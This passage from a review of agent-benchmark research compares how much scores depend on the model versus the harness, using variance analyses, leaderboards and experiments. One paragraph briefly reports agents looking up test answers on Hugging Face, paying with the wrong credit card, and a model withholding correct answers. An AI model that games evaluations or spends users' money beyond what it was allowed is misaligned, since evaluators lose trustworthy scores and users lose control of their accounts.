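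In a small study, noise can easily look like an interaction between model and harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a comparison on 15 customer-service tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in each of two harnesses and by about three tasks in another. But when the researchers repeated one of Sonnet's runs with nothing changed, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a gain of two tasks, which is about as much as its lead over Haiku varied between harnesses.

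### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most datasets are far less complete than Wang and colleagues' grid. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) collected 21,730 runs by nine models on nine tests of coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had run four or more of the models in the same harness on only two of the nine tests. The new leaderboard is still uneven because most of its harnesses are specialised for a single test.

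Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the tests. Some agents had searched for the answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. Others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one customer-service harness because it contained leaked test data. If they had kept it, a variance analysis would have counted the leak as a benefit of the harness. On another test, the prompt told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld correct answers it had found, which a variance analysis would count as a weakness of the model.

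In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's results for 18 models. Their initial regression predicted the log-odds of success from the logarithm of the cost and the test used, and explained about 52% of the variation after adjusting for the number of terms. They then added either a term for each model or a term for each harness. The harness terms improved the fit more, so they concluded that harnesses explained more of the variation in price and performance than models did.

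This result concerns performance at a given cost rather than how much each choice raises the score. Stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for cost removes some of their advantage. A harness that reaches the same score with fewer tokens looks better in this analysis than it would on scores alone. Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which a specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

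The design of the leaderboard probably favours harnesses too. A harness that appears on only one test has a term fitted to that test, while each model has one term for all its tests. If a model is excellent at science and poor at web navigation, its term can capture only its average ability. Claude Code appears in the data with Claude models, so its term may also include some of those models' ability.

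Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from a later version of the leaderboard without controlling for cost. They estimated about a 50% probability that model effects varied more than harness effects, so the data can't show which varies more, or that the two are equally important. Harnesses seemed to differ more than models in which tasks they did well on (84% probability). Two harnesses with similar averages may therefore solve rather different tasks.

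The uncertainty is large because each test has only two or three harnesses, and adding tasks hardly helps. Let M be the variance of the model effects, I the variance of the interactions between model and harness, and k the number of harnesses. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

M/(M + I/k),

where 1 would be perfect. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation test, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

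### Coding leaderboards

Public coding leaderboards include many more harnesses, but the teams that submit results choose which models to pair with them. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified. On the log-odds scale, models accounted for 53% of the variance, harnesses for 38% and particular pairs of model and harness for 9%.

The 38% is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. If a model and a harness appear only with each other, it is impossible to separate their effects using the scores alone, so the split depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness ran at least two models. The harness's share fell to 14%, with a range of 2% to 39%.

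Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better data because more than half of its 55 models appear in several harnesses and most runs include five attempts at each task. Bulut attributed 88% of the differences in its scores to the model, 8% to the harness and 4% to the particular combination of the two.

*How good is your harness?* reports a very different result for the same test, with the best choice of harness raising scores about as much as the best choice of model. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring effects by their variance, which exaggerates the difference between large and small effects because it is a squared quantity. In Bulut's analysis, the variance of the model effects is 11 times that of the harness effects, but their standard deviation is only 3.3 times as large. The rest could come from the choice of runs, since the best model has a smaller advantage when the models are closer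 in ability.

A better harness can be worth having even if harnesses account for only a small share of the variance in scores. By Bulut's estimates, a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise a score of 50% to about 62%, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it to 82%. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that developers should disclose the harness, cite a change of harness that raised a Terminal-Bench 2 score from 69.7% to 77.0%. This is a gain of 0.38 on the log-odds scale, less than one standard deviation of Bulut's harness effects (0.47), so gains of this size are compatible with a harness share of only 8%.

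Once the model is known, though, knowing the harness improves predictions of a new score only slightly. Bulut used both to predict Terminal-Bench runs whose model and harness had both appeared in other runs, and the predictions were off by an average of 4.1 points. Predicting each score from the average of the same model's other runs gave an error of 4.9 points. For new model-harness pairs on SWE-bench Verified, the error was 7.4 points with the harness and 7.2 without it, so knowing the harness didn't help.

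Leaderboards may also understate interactions, because teams have little reason to submit a model that works badly in their harness. An experiment that runs every combination includes those bad matches. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models in four harnesses on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with four attempts at each. These are the average scores for three of the models.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
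|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.4% | 26.1% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek | 45.8% | 40.4% | 44.7% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 21.6% | 39.6% | 33.1% | 34.6% |

Moving from DeepAgents to OpenCode raised MiniMax's score by 18 points and lowered DeepSeek's by five. In this table, the model accounts for 67% of the variance, the harness for 5%, and the interaction between them for 28%. Much of that interaction comes from MiniMax's poor result in DeepAgents, so a leaderboard that omitted this pair would make harnesses look more interchangeable than they are.

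### How the choice of models changes the answer

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in scientific agents' success to the model and 1.5% to the harness. They ran three models in two harnesses more than 25,000 times in their Corral environments, which cover eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation, circuit analysis and the identification of unknown compounds.

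The 41.4% is the share attributed to "reasoning ability", which Ríos-García and colleagues estimated for each model in each domain from separate diagnostic questions. This share differs from the model effect defined above because it can include a model's special strength in one domain, which an ordinary analysis would count as an interaction between model and task. The domain and the scope of the task accounted for another 30.1%.

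The study's choice of harnesses and models also made it likely that the harness's share would be small. Both harnesses were simple loops with access to the same tools, and differed mainly in how the model requested them. The models ranged from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The study is good evidence that the choice between these two loops hardly matters. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that better harnesses alone can't fix the faults in the agents' reasoning, because it tested no harness designed to fix them.

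*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the sample matters. It tested 19 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. An attempt passed only if it met every correctness and safety requirement. The December version covers 84,600 attempts, with three reasoning-effort settings for each model.

For the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, average scores ranged from 42.2% to 44.7% by harness and from 18.8% to 62.5% by model. The best and worst models were 47.9 points apart in a typical harness, while the best and worst harnesses were 8.3 points apart for a typical model. Comparing more models than harnesses tends to widen the gap between models, but this explains little of the nearly sixfold difference. Among the five best models, the gap between models shrank to 7.9 points, less than the 9.6-point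 gap between harnesses.

The contrast is even greater under the variance formula. The table compares results calculated from the published scores of *ShellBench* and *When Agents Fail* with the shares that Wang et al. and Bulut reported.

| Data | Models | Harnesses | Model's share | Harness's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench*, all models run in every harness | 18 | 5 | 94% | 0.4% | 5% |
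| *ShellBench*, five best models | 5 | 5 | 19% | 40% | 41% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Bulut) | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (*When Agents Fail*) | 3 | 4 | 67% | 5% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs (Bulut) | 111 | 65 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs (Bulut) | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Medical tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 5 | 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% |

Wang and colleagues' remaining 18% is noise, which the other rows include mostly under interaction.

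Both *ShellBench* rows use the same harnesses, tasks and attempts. Leaving out the 13 weaker models raised the harness's share from almost nothing to 40%. Koc and colleagues point out that choosing the five models by their scores makes the gap between them look narrow, so the result may not hold for strong models in general. It still applies to someone who has already decided to use one of the best models on this test and is choosing a harness.

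The harnesses have similar average scores, but the choice of harness has large and opposite effects on different models. Claude Code was the worst harness for seven of the 18 models and the best for six. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% in Claude Code and 64.7% in Codex, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 35.4% in Claude Code and 19.6% in Codex. Each of these scores averages about 900 attempts, so luck on individual attempts can't explain differences this large.

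Some of the low scores may again reflect missing work. Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its attempts failed every requirement, compared with none in Pi. Koc and colleagues treat failing every requirement as a sign that the agent delivered nothing.

### Cost, time limits and tasks

*ShellBench* also shows why an analysis that controls for cost can favour harnesses. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, although its scores were only three points apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $0.06 in Pi and $0.48 in Claude Code, and scored 21.2% and 23.4%. The scores within each pair are close, but a regression like Gundlach and colleagues' would rate the cheaper harness as much better.

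Time limits can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that raising the budget for each task closed the gap. For the same models and tasks, an analysis would attribute a large share of the variance to the harness under a strict limit but might find almost no harness effect under a generous one.

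A harness can also help on one test and hurt on another, which reduces its average effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that, across several safety tests, the interaction between harness and test explained 1.5% of the variance, about 3.2 times as much as the harness's average effect, which explained about 0.5%. Both effects were small. The share of variance attributed to the harness across many tests may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on any one of them.

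### No comparison with the model alone

None of these datasets measures what a harness adds to a model working alone on AIME or GPQA. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard includes neither test, and the other studies use coding, medical, scientific, everyday or safety tasks. Hardy and colleagues also analysed part of the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 tasks from 29 tests, but it includes no runs by a model alone. It has one question from GPQA Diamond, which only one of 18 pairs of model and harness solved. They left GPQA out of their variance analysis because the index has so few GPQA questions.

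Adding runs without a harness could greatly change the shares. Gundlach and colleagues note that many harnesses would look "comparatively amazing" against a baseline that allowed no tool calls. If the invented models A and B each scored zero on a coding test without a harness, adding those scores to the first table as a third harness condition would raise the harness's share from 44% to 90%. On AIME, where strong models score around 90% without a harness, the same addition would create far less variance. A harness share measured on coding tasks therefore can't be applied to reasoning tests.

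## Whether stronger models gain less from a harness

The same harness can help one model and hurt another, as with Gemma and Qwen in AlphaDiana. A popular hypothesis is that stronger models gain less from a harness, which would make such differences predictable. *Fragments* (2026), a column on software practice, raises the question of whether models will become so good that they no longer need harnesses. The columnist sees little use in guessing, but reports that for now harnesses make weaker models useful.

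There are two reasons to expect the gain to shrink. A stronger model fails fewer problems, so it has less headroom. It may also plan, check its work and recover from errors without being told to, in which case a harness that enforces these steps adds little. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

gain = h(1 − b),

where b is the baseline score and h is the share of the baseline failures that the harness removes, after subtracting any new failures it causes. If headroom is the only thing that changes, b rises and h stays the same. If the model already does the harness's work, h falls. But a stronger model might also make better use of what a harness gives it, which would raise h.

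### Code-search tools across model sizes

Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, tested nine open-weight models on 500 tasks from SWE-bench. The models had to name the functions that needed changing, without fixing them. An answer counted as correct if the model's first ten suggestions included every function the real fix changed. In the baseline, the models could search the code for exact text with grep, read files and list folders. The full set of tools added a search by meaning and a map of how pieces of code refer to one another. Bellam set the hypotheses and the analysis before drawing the tasks, and ran each model five times per task in each condition.

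| Model | Grep only | All tools | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 | 6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 | 4% |

The 1.7B and 4B models gained an average of 6.3 points more than the 32B model (95% range 3.9 to 8.9), so the main prediction held. The decline was not steady, since gains rose up to 4B and the 14B model still gained 7.3 points. The 32B model failed 71% of the tasks without the extra tools, so a ceiling on the score can't explain its smaller gain.

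The better explanation is that the 32B model often found the code it needed without the extra tools. With grep alone, its search results showed every function it needed in 63% of runs, compared with 37% for the 4B model. The extra tools raised these figures by about 5 and 23 points. Bellam calls this a lack of headroom, but the headroom here is room to improve at finding the code, and the 32B model had less of it because it was more capable. The runs in which the 32B model missed a function also seem to have been harder, because the extra tools reduced the number of such runs by less than a fifth, compared with more than a third for the 4B model.

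Two further experiments make this a better test of the hypothesis than most. In the first, Bellam gave the models placebo tools, which had the same names and output format as the real ones but returned random code from the repository. The real tools beat the placebos for eight of the nine models, so the gain came from the information rather than from having more tools. In the second, Bellam added a line showing the right functions to the first search result. Compared with a line of decoys, this raised accuracy by 6.9 points at 1.7B, 16.4 at 4B and 21.4 at 32B. The largest model used this help best, although it needed it least often. Very small models may need a lot of help but be unable to use it, which would explain why the gain from the tools peaked at 4B.

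The gain also depends on what the baseline harness offers. When the models had only a command line, adding the same tools raised the 32B model's accuracy by 10.2 points and the 4B model's by 12.8. The 32B model found the needed code less than half as often with the plain command line as with the original grep tool, so it had more to gain. Results from the command-line baseline alone would have given much weaker evidence that stronger models gain less from a harness.

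Part of the small models' gain comes from formatting. The tools print function names in the format the test requires, and the 4B model gave at least one valid name in 83% of runs with the tools, compared with 44% without them. But the 32B model still gained the least of all nine models on the easier task of naming the right files, where this format doesn't matter.

### Harnesses that models write for other models

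The results look different on a set of answer-based reasoning tests. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones. The 3,900 questions came from four tests and were about what story characters know, believe or want. Each builder model could practise on 5% of the questions. Five builders wrote harnesses for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash, with three repeats each.

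With harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 48.8% to 75.0%, and Gemini-3.5-flash's rose from 76.1% to 87.1%. GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker model, gained more than twice as many points (26.2 against 11.0). Nearly all of that difference arises because it had more failures to fix, since the harnesses removed similar shares of each model's failures (51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini-3.5-flash).

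Qian and colleagues report a "headroom law", a correlation of 0.75 between a model's headroom on a test and its gain. Part of this correlation follows from how the two are defined. The gain is the final score minus the baseline, and headroom is 100% minus the baseline, so a high baseline lowers both. If a harness answered every question with a fixed program and never called the model, every model would end up with the same score, and each extra point of baseline would reduce the gain by exactly one point. Some of the harnesses came close to this. One that Opus 4.7 wrote answered essentially all the questions with code and rules, and scored 87.9%.

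The individual tests are more informative than the correlation. On BigToM, both models started near 50%, so they had about the same room to improve. The stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash, gained 42 points, and GPT-5.4-mini gained 39. On the two tests where Gemini-3.5-flash started at 82% and 98%, its average score fell by four and two points, respectively. Across all four tests, its score fell in nine of 20 pairings of builder and test, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell in none.

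### Cheaper and stronger coding models

A comparison within one model family gives the hypothesis more support. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 in the terminal-only Terminus-2 and in Codex CLI.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 20% |
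| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 23% |

If each score comes from one run on the 731 public tasks, the gap between the largest and smallest gains is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. Broken tasks don't explain the gap, because even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, Codex would have removed 22% of GPT-5.4's failures on the remaining tasks and 45% of nano's. Codex seems to supply something that the smaller models need and the full model mostly doesn't.

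The evidence across developers is weaker. The business-software company Ramp tested models as coding agents in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic harness with only a command line. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) compared how much performance each of 13 models lost in the generic harness with its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Stronger models tended to lose less, and the index explained about 30% of the variation in loss (R² = 0.304, p = 0.051).

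With 13 models, that result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.85. The p-value is also somewhat too low, because micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same data. Some pairs of models don't fit the pattern. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points in the generic harness and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Terra solved 70.4% of the tasks in its own harness, more than Opus 5.5 did in its own, yet Opus gained 3.4 points in the generic harness. How closely a developer trains its models to its own harness could matter as much as the models' ability.

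The most striking contrast comes from *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026), which had agents build a web service that had to pass 178 hidden acceptance tests. Every run used Codex, which is already a harness. Jain uses "harness" to mean what was added to Codex, namely machine-readable specifications, worked examples and checks that the agent could run as it worked. GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all ten runs both with and without the addition. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in three of ten runs without it and in all ten with it. If the addition made no difference, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

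Luna clearly benefited, but Sol's result is little evidence for or against the hypothesis, because Sol already succeeded all ten times and its score couldn't rise. A model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed ten times in a row about one time in 20, so the addition could have made Sol a good deal more reliable without changing its score.

The scoring rule enlarges Luna's gain. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (Foma, 2026), an AI agent's summary of the experiment, reports that Luna's rejected runs still passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. They failed on details such as a wrong status code or a misnamed setting. If runs were scored by the share of tests passed, Luna's baseline would be at least 87%, and its gain would be at most 13 points instead of 70. Foma also notes that the experiment covered a single service with an unusually detailed brief, at low reasoning effort.

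A cheap model in a good harness can sometimes replace an expensive one. In Jain's test, Luna with the addition could replace Sol without it, at $0.27 per run instead of $0.41. Adding it to Sol raised Sol's cost to $2.68. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76% across all the harnesses written for it, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 62% alone. But those harnesses were fitted to one service or to four tests. Bellam's tools were more general, and Qwen3-4B with all of them still scored 4.6 points below Qwen3-32B with only grep.

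### GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several facts, so a model needs tools even though it is graded only on its final answer. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the prediction that harnesses would matter less for frontier models, then ran five models in three harnesses.

The baseline was the simple ReAct loop. The second harness divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a plan before it could use any tools. Each model had three attempts at 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with reasoning switched off. The table shows the gap in points between each model's scores with its best and worst harness. A fault in Anthropic's service ended some attempts by Claude models early, so the table shows the Level 2 gap both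 with those attempts excluded and with them marked wrong.

| Model | Level 1, faulty attempts left out | Level 2, faulty attempts left out | Level 2, faulty attempts marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On Level 1, the gap between the harnesses shrinks as Claude models get stronger, as predicted, but on Level 2 it doesn't. Opus scored 56% on Level 2 in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, the largest gap in the study. Using a regression, Starace found that the effect of the harness differed between models and rejected the prediction that stronger models gain less. The contrast between levels is partly a ceiling effect, since Opus could gain up to 44 points on Level 2 and only about 17 on Level 1. But the better harness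 also removed a far larger share of Opus's failures on Level 2 than on Level 1, more than 60%, which a ceiling doesn't explain.

The evidence that Opus, the strongest Claude model, gained most is weaker than the table's middle column suggests. Opus lost about a fifth of its Level 2 attempts in the second harness to the fault. If Opus would have failed those questions anyway, leaving them out inflates that harness's score, and the true gap could be as small as 14 points, which is still substantial but smaller than Haiku's.

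The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model steered page by page, while the other two had a web search and a text editor. For Opus, these two structured harnesses improved the log-odds of success over ReAct by almost the same amount, 1.20 and 1.29, although they organise the work differently. The simplest explanation is that much of the 28-point gap came from the tools they shared. METR found no advantage for Claude Code over ReAct with Opus 4.5, which also suggests that a simple loop needn't hold back a strong Claude model.

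A gap between harnesses doesn't always mean that one of them helped, either. Haiku, the weakest model, had the largest gap on Level 1 mostly because the third harness hurt it, and its score there fell to 23%. The gap also can't be negative, so chance alone would produce a gap of a few points, which may fully explain GPT-5.5's results.

### ARC-AGI-3

Some of the largest harness gains for strong models are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. The test measures reasoning through hundreds of interactive steps rather than a single answer.

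The official ARC-AGI-3 harness is deliberately plain. It originally discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

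*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) went much further with the same model. Rodionov built a general agent on Codex, which could write programs and keep files, and compared it with an agent organised specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent sorted observations by level and attempt, had to maintain a written description of how the game worked, and used a script to handle restarts. It received no extra rules or solutions. The general agent could have set up most of this organisation itself, and its instructions explicitly allowed it to.

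| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Gain in points | Shortfall removed | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 25.6 | 35% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 20.7 | 42% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 | 73% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8.3 | 79% | 1.7 |

"Shortfall" is the distance from a score of 100%, and it includes lost efficiency as well as failures. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the gain from the harness falls by two thirds in points but more than doubles as a share of the shortfall. The extra cost is also much smaller at the strongest setting. Even at maximum effort, GPT-5.6-sol evidently did not set up procedures as good as the supplied ones, which it followed very well.

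Rodionov also made a smaller change to isolate one of these procedures. It used a version of the general agent that was told to stop and report difficulties, and added a script that restarted the game after each loss. Although the agent already knew when it should restart, the script closed 34% to 60% of the gap between that version and the specialised agent. The specialised agent always used more tokens, so extra computation may account for some of its lead, but Rodionov's design doesn't measure how much.

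GPT-6 Astra, a still stronger model, gained even more from a change of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on a partly private set of games in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. A second harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 99.9% in that harness, at a cost of $18,817, compared with $26,098 in the standard one. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness.

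Extra computation can't explain the gain, because spending fell. Astra gained 37 points from much the same two changes that had gained GPT-5.6 Sol 25, although the games and reasoning settings differed. The model mattered even more than the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the standard harness. Astra was capable enough to do far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with poor memory, but it couldn't recover reasoning that the harness had discarded.

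### Separating a ceiling from ability

The studies fall into three groups when sorted by the share of failures the harness removed instead of by points gained. For ARC-AGI-3, this is again the share of the shortfall removed.

| Comparison, weaker model first | Gains in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and 32B, code search (Bellam) | 10.1 and 2.6 | 11% and 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Pro (Center for AI Safety) | 14.7 and 4.2 | 23% and 8% |
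| GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, story questions (Qian and colleagues) | 26.2 and 11.0 | 51% and 46% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, specialised ARC-AGI-3 agent (Rodionov) | 25.6 and 8.3 | 35% and 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept (OpenAI; The Next Web) | 25.0 and 37.2 | 29% and over 99% |

The gain in points is smaller for the stronger model in four of the five rows, but only the two coding rows clearly show the harness becoming less useful. Tools on HLE follow the same pattern, removing 22% of Opus 4.6's errors and 10% of Fable 5.1's. The harness was about as effective for both models on the story questions, and more effective for the stronger one on ARC-AGI-3.

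These results would all fit the explanation that a stronger model has less need for help it can provide for itself, such as a better way to search a repository. It still can't recover memory that the harness deletes, and it may not think of a useful procedure even when it is free to use one. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many ways besides the kind of help the harness gives.

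The share of failures that a harness removes is also an imperfect measure. The problems a strong model still fails are harder than those a weak model fails, and some may have wrong answer keys. The share could therefore fall for stronger models because the harness cannot fix their remaining failures, even if those models have not learned to do what the harness does.

A cleaner design would give both models the same baseline score. The best models score too high on AIME and GPQA Diamond for this, but puzzles like those in *MathConstraint* would work well because a program can generate them at any size. An experimenter could enlarge the puzzles until each model solved half of them without the harness, then add the harness and compare the gains. The attempts used to choose the size must be separate from those used to measure the baseline, or luck in the first set will distort the comparison.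 If the stronger model still gained less, a ceiling on scores could not explain the difference. BigToM came close to this design by accident, and both models gained equally on it.

To learn what the stronger model is doing differently, an experimenter has to measure the step that the harness is supposed to supply, because matching baselines doesn't reveal it. Bellam did so by counting how often each model found the right code unaided and by planting the answer in its search results. Starace's logs allow a similar measurement of recovery from errors. On Level 2, 38% of the attempts that hit a tool error in ReAct still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% with the planner, actor and rater. These are averages over five models. If the strongest models recovered as often in ReAct as in the structured harness, that would be direct evidence that they no longer need its help to recover from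 errors.

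## When a gain can be credited to the harness

A harness caused a gain if the same model would have scored lower on the same tasks in the baseline condition. An evaluator can't observe the same attempt under both conditions, so they have to compare separate runs. Any other difference between the runs might explain the gain instead.

### Ruling out other explanations

The model must be the same in both conditions, and a shared name doesn't guarantee this. Companies that host the same model may allow different context lengths or store its weights at lower precision, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators therefore need to record the host, the version and the reasoning effort.

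The baseline needs the same care, because some products sold as a single model already contain a harness. Scientific American describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in an opaque framework. If a researcher puts that product in a harness and compares it with the product alone, both sides of the comparison include a harness.

Extra computation is often the most likely alternative explanation for a gain. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a case in which one model received the same prompt in two harnesses. As a single agent, the model spent 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game, while in a fuller harness with several agents it spent six hours and $200 and produced a working one. But $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, and one of those might have worked.

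A developer can credit a gain to the harness as a whole, including the computation it uses, just by reporting how much it used, but can credit the harness's design only if the systems being compared use the same amount of computation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends giving a strong single agent the same total budget for tokens and tools as the multi-agent system it is compared with.

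A large ratio can also rest on few tasks. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold difference on SWE-Bench Mobile, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. With 50 tasks, that means it solved one task in OpenCode and six in Cursor. Even if those six included OpenCode's one, McNemar's test gives p = 0.06. Repeated runs would help if evaluators also reported crashed runs. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents in *Rollout Cards* and found that none reported how many runs had failed.

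Finally, the harness must not give the model easier access to leaked answers, and its designers must not have tuned it on the test questions. NAAIMES recommends setting aside a handful of questions for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. One year's AIME has 30 problems, so this split would leave six to nine for the final score. A single run at 90% on nine problems has a standard error of 10 percentage points. It would be better to tune on earlier years' exams and keep a whole new exam for the final score.

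### A new model in a new harness

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 72% on a test of 500 coding tasks in its new harness, and that its old model scored 58% in the old harness. The announcement gives scores for two of the four combinations of model and harness, and the 14-point gain is compatible with a wide range of scores for the other two.

| Old model, new harness | New model, old harness | Harness gain with the old model | Harness gain with the new model |
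|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| 60% | 70% | 2 | 2 |
| 58% | 58% | 0 | 14 |
| 72% | 72% | 14 | 0 |
| 50% | 52% | −8 | 20 |

Most of the gain can be credited to the harness in the first row and to the model in the second. In the third, neither change helps without the other. In the fourth, either change alone produces as much gain as both together. The last row could arise if the company had fitted each harness closely to the model it was built for.

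A customer who adopts both the new model and the new harness gains 14 points in every row, and doesn't need to know how much each contributed. But one who keeps the old model and adopts only the new harness could gain 14 points or lose eight, and can't tell which from the announcement.

Running the two missing combinations once may not be enough. If repeated runs give different results on 13% of tasks, as on the hard tasks in Liu and Han's study, each harness gain has a standard error of 1.6 points. The difference between the two gains, which shows whether the harness suits one model better, has a standard error of 2.3 points. One run of each combination could therefore be enough to distinguish the first row from the third, but could easily miss a difference of three or four points between the gains. On a 50-task test, the standard error of that difference would be about seven points.

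On AIME, the company could also run both models alone, which would show whether either harness beats having none.

### The case for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that agent scores aren't valid for comparing models unless the developers disclose the harness. A score depends on both the model and the harness, though readers usually attribute it to the model alone. If two models ran in different, undisclosed harnesses, the gap between their scores could come from the models or the harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in Scale Labs' standard harness, while a change of harness raised Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability, so it doesn't apply to an AIME problem that a model answers in one response.

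Two designs allow a valid comparison of models. In a locked design, every model runs in the same specified harness, which gives a clear ranking that holds only for that harness. In a factorial design, several models each run in several harnesses, and the evaluator reports how much scores vary with the model and with the harness, and how often two models swap places in the ranking when the harness changes. The smallest factorial design has two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, environment and stopping rules held constant.

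Zhang and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and two runs per combination. Their "improved" harness compresses the context and retries failed tool calls. The "full" harness also checks each step, detects loops and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
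| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

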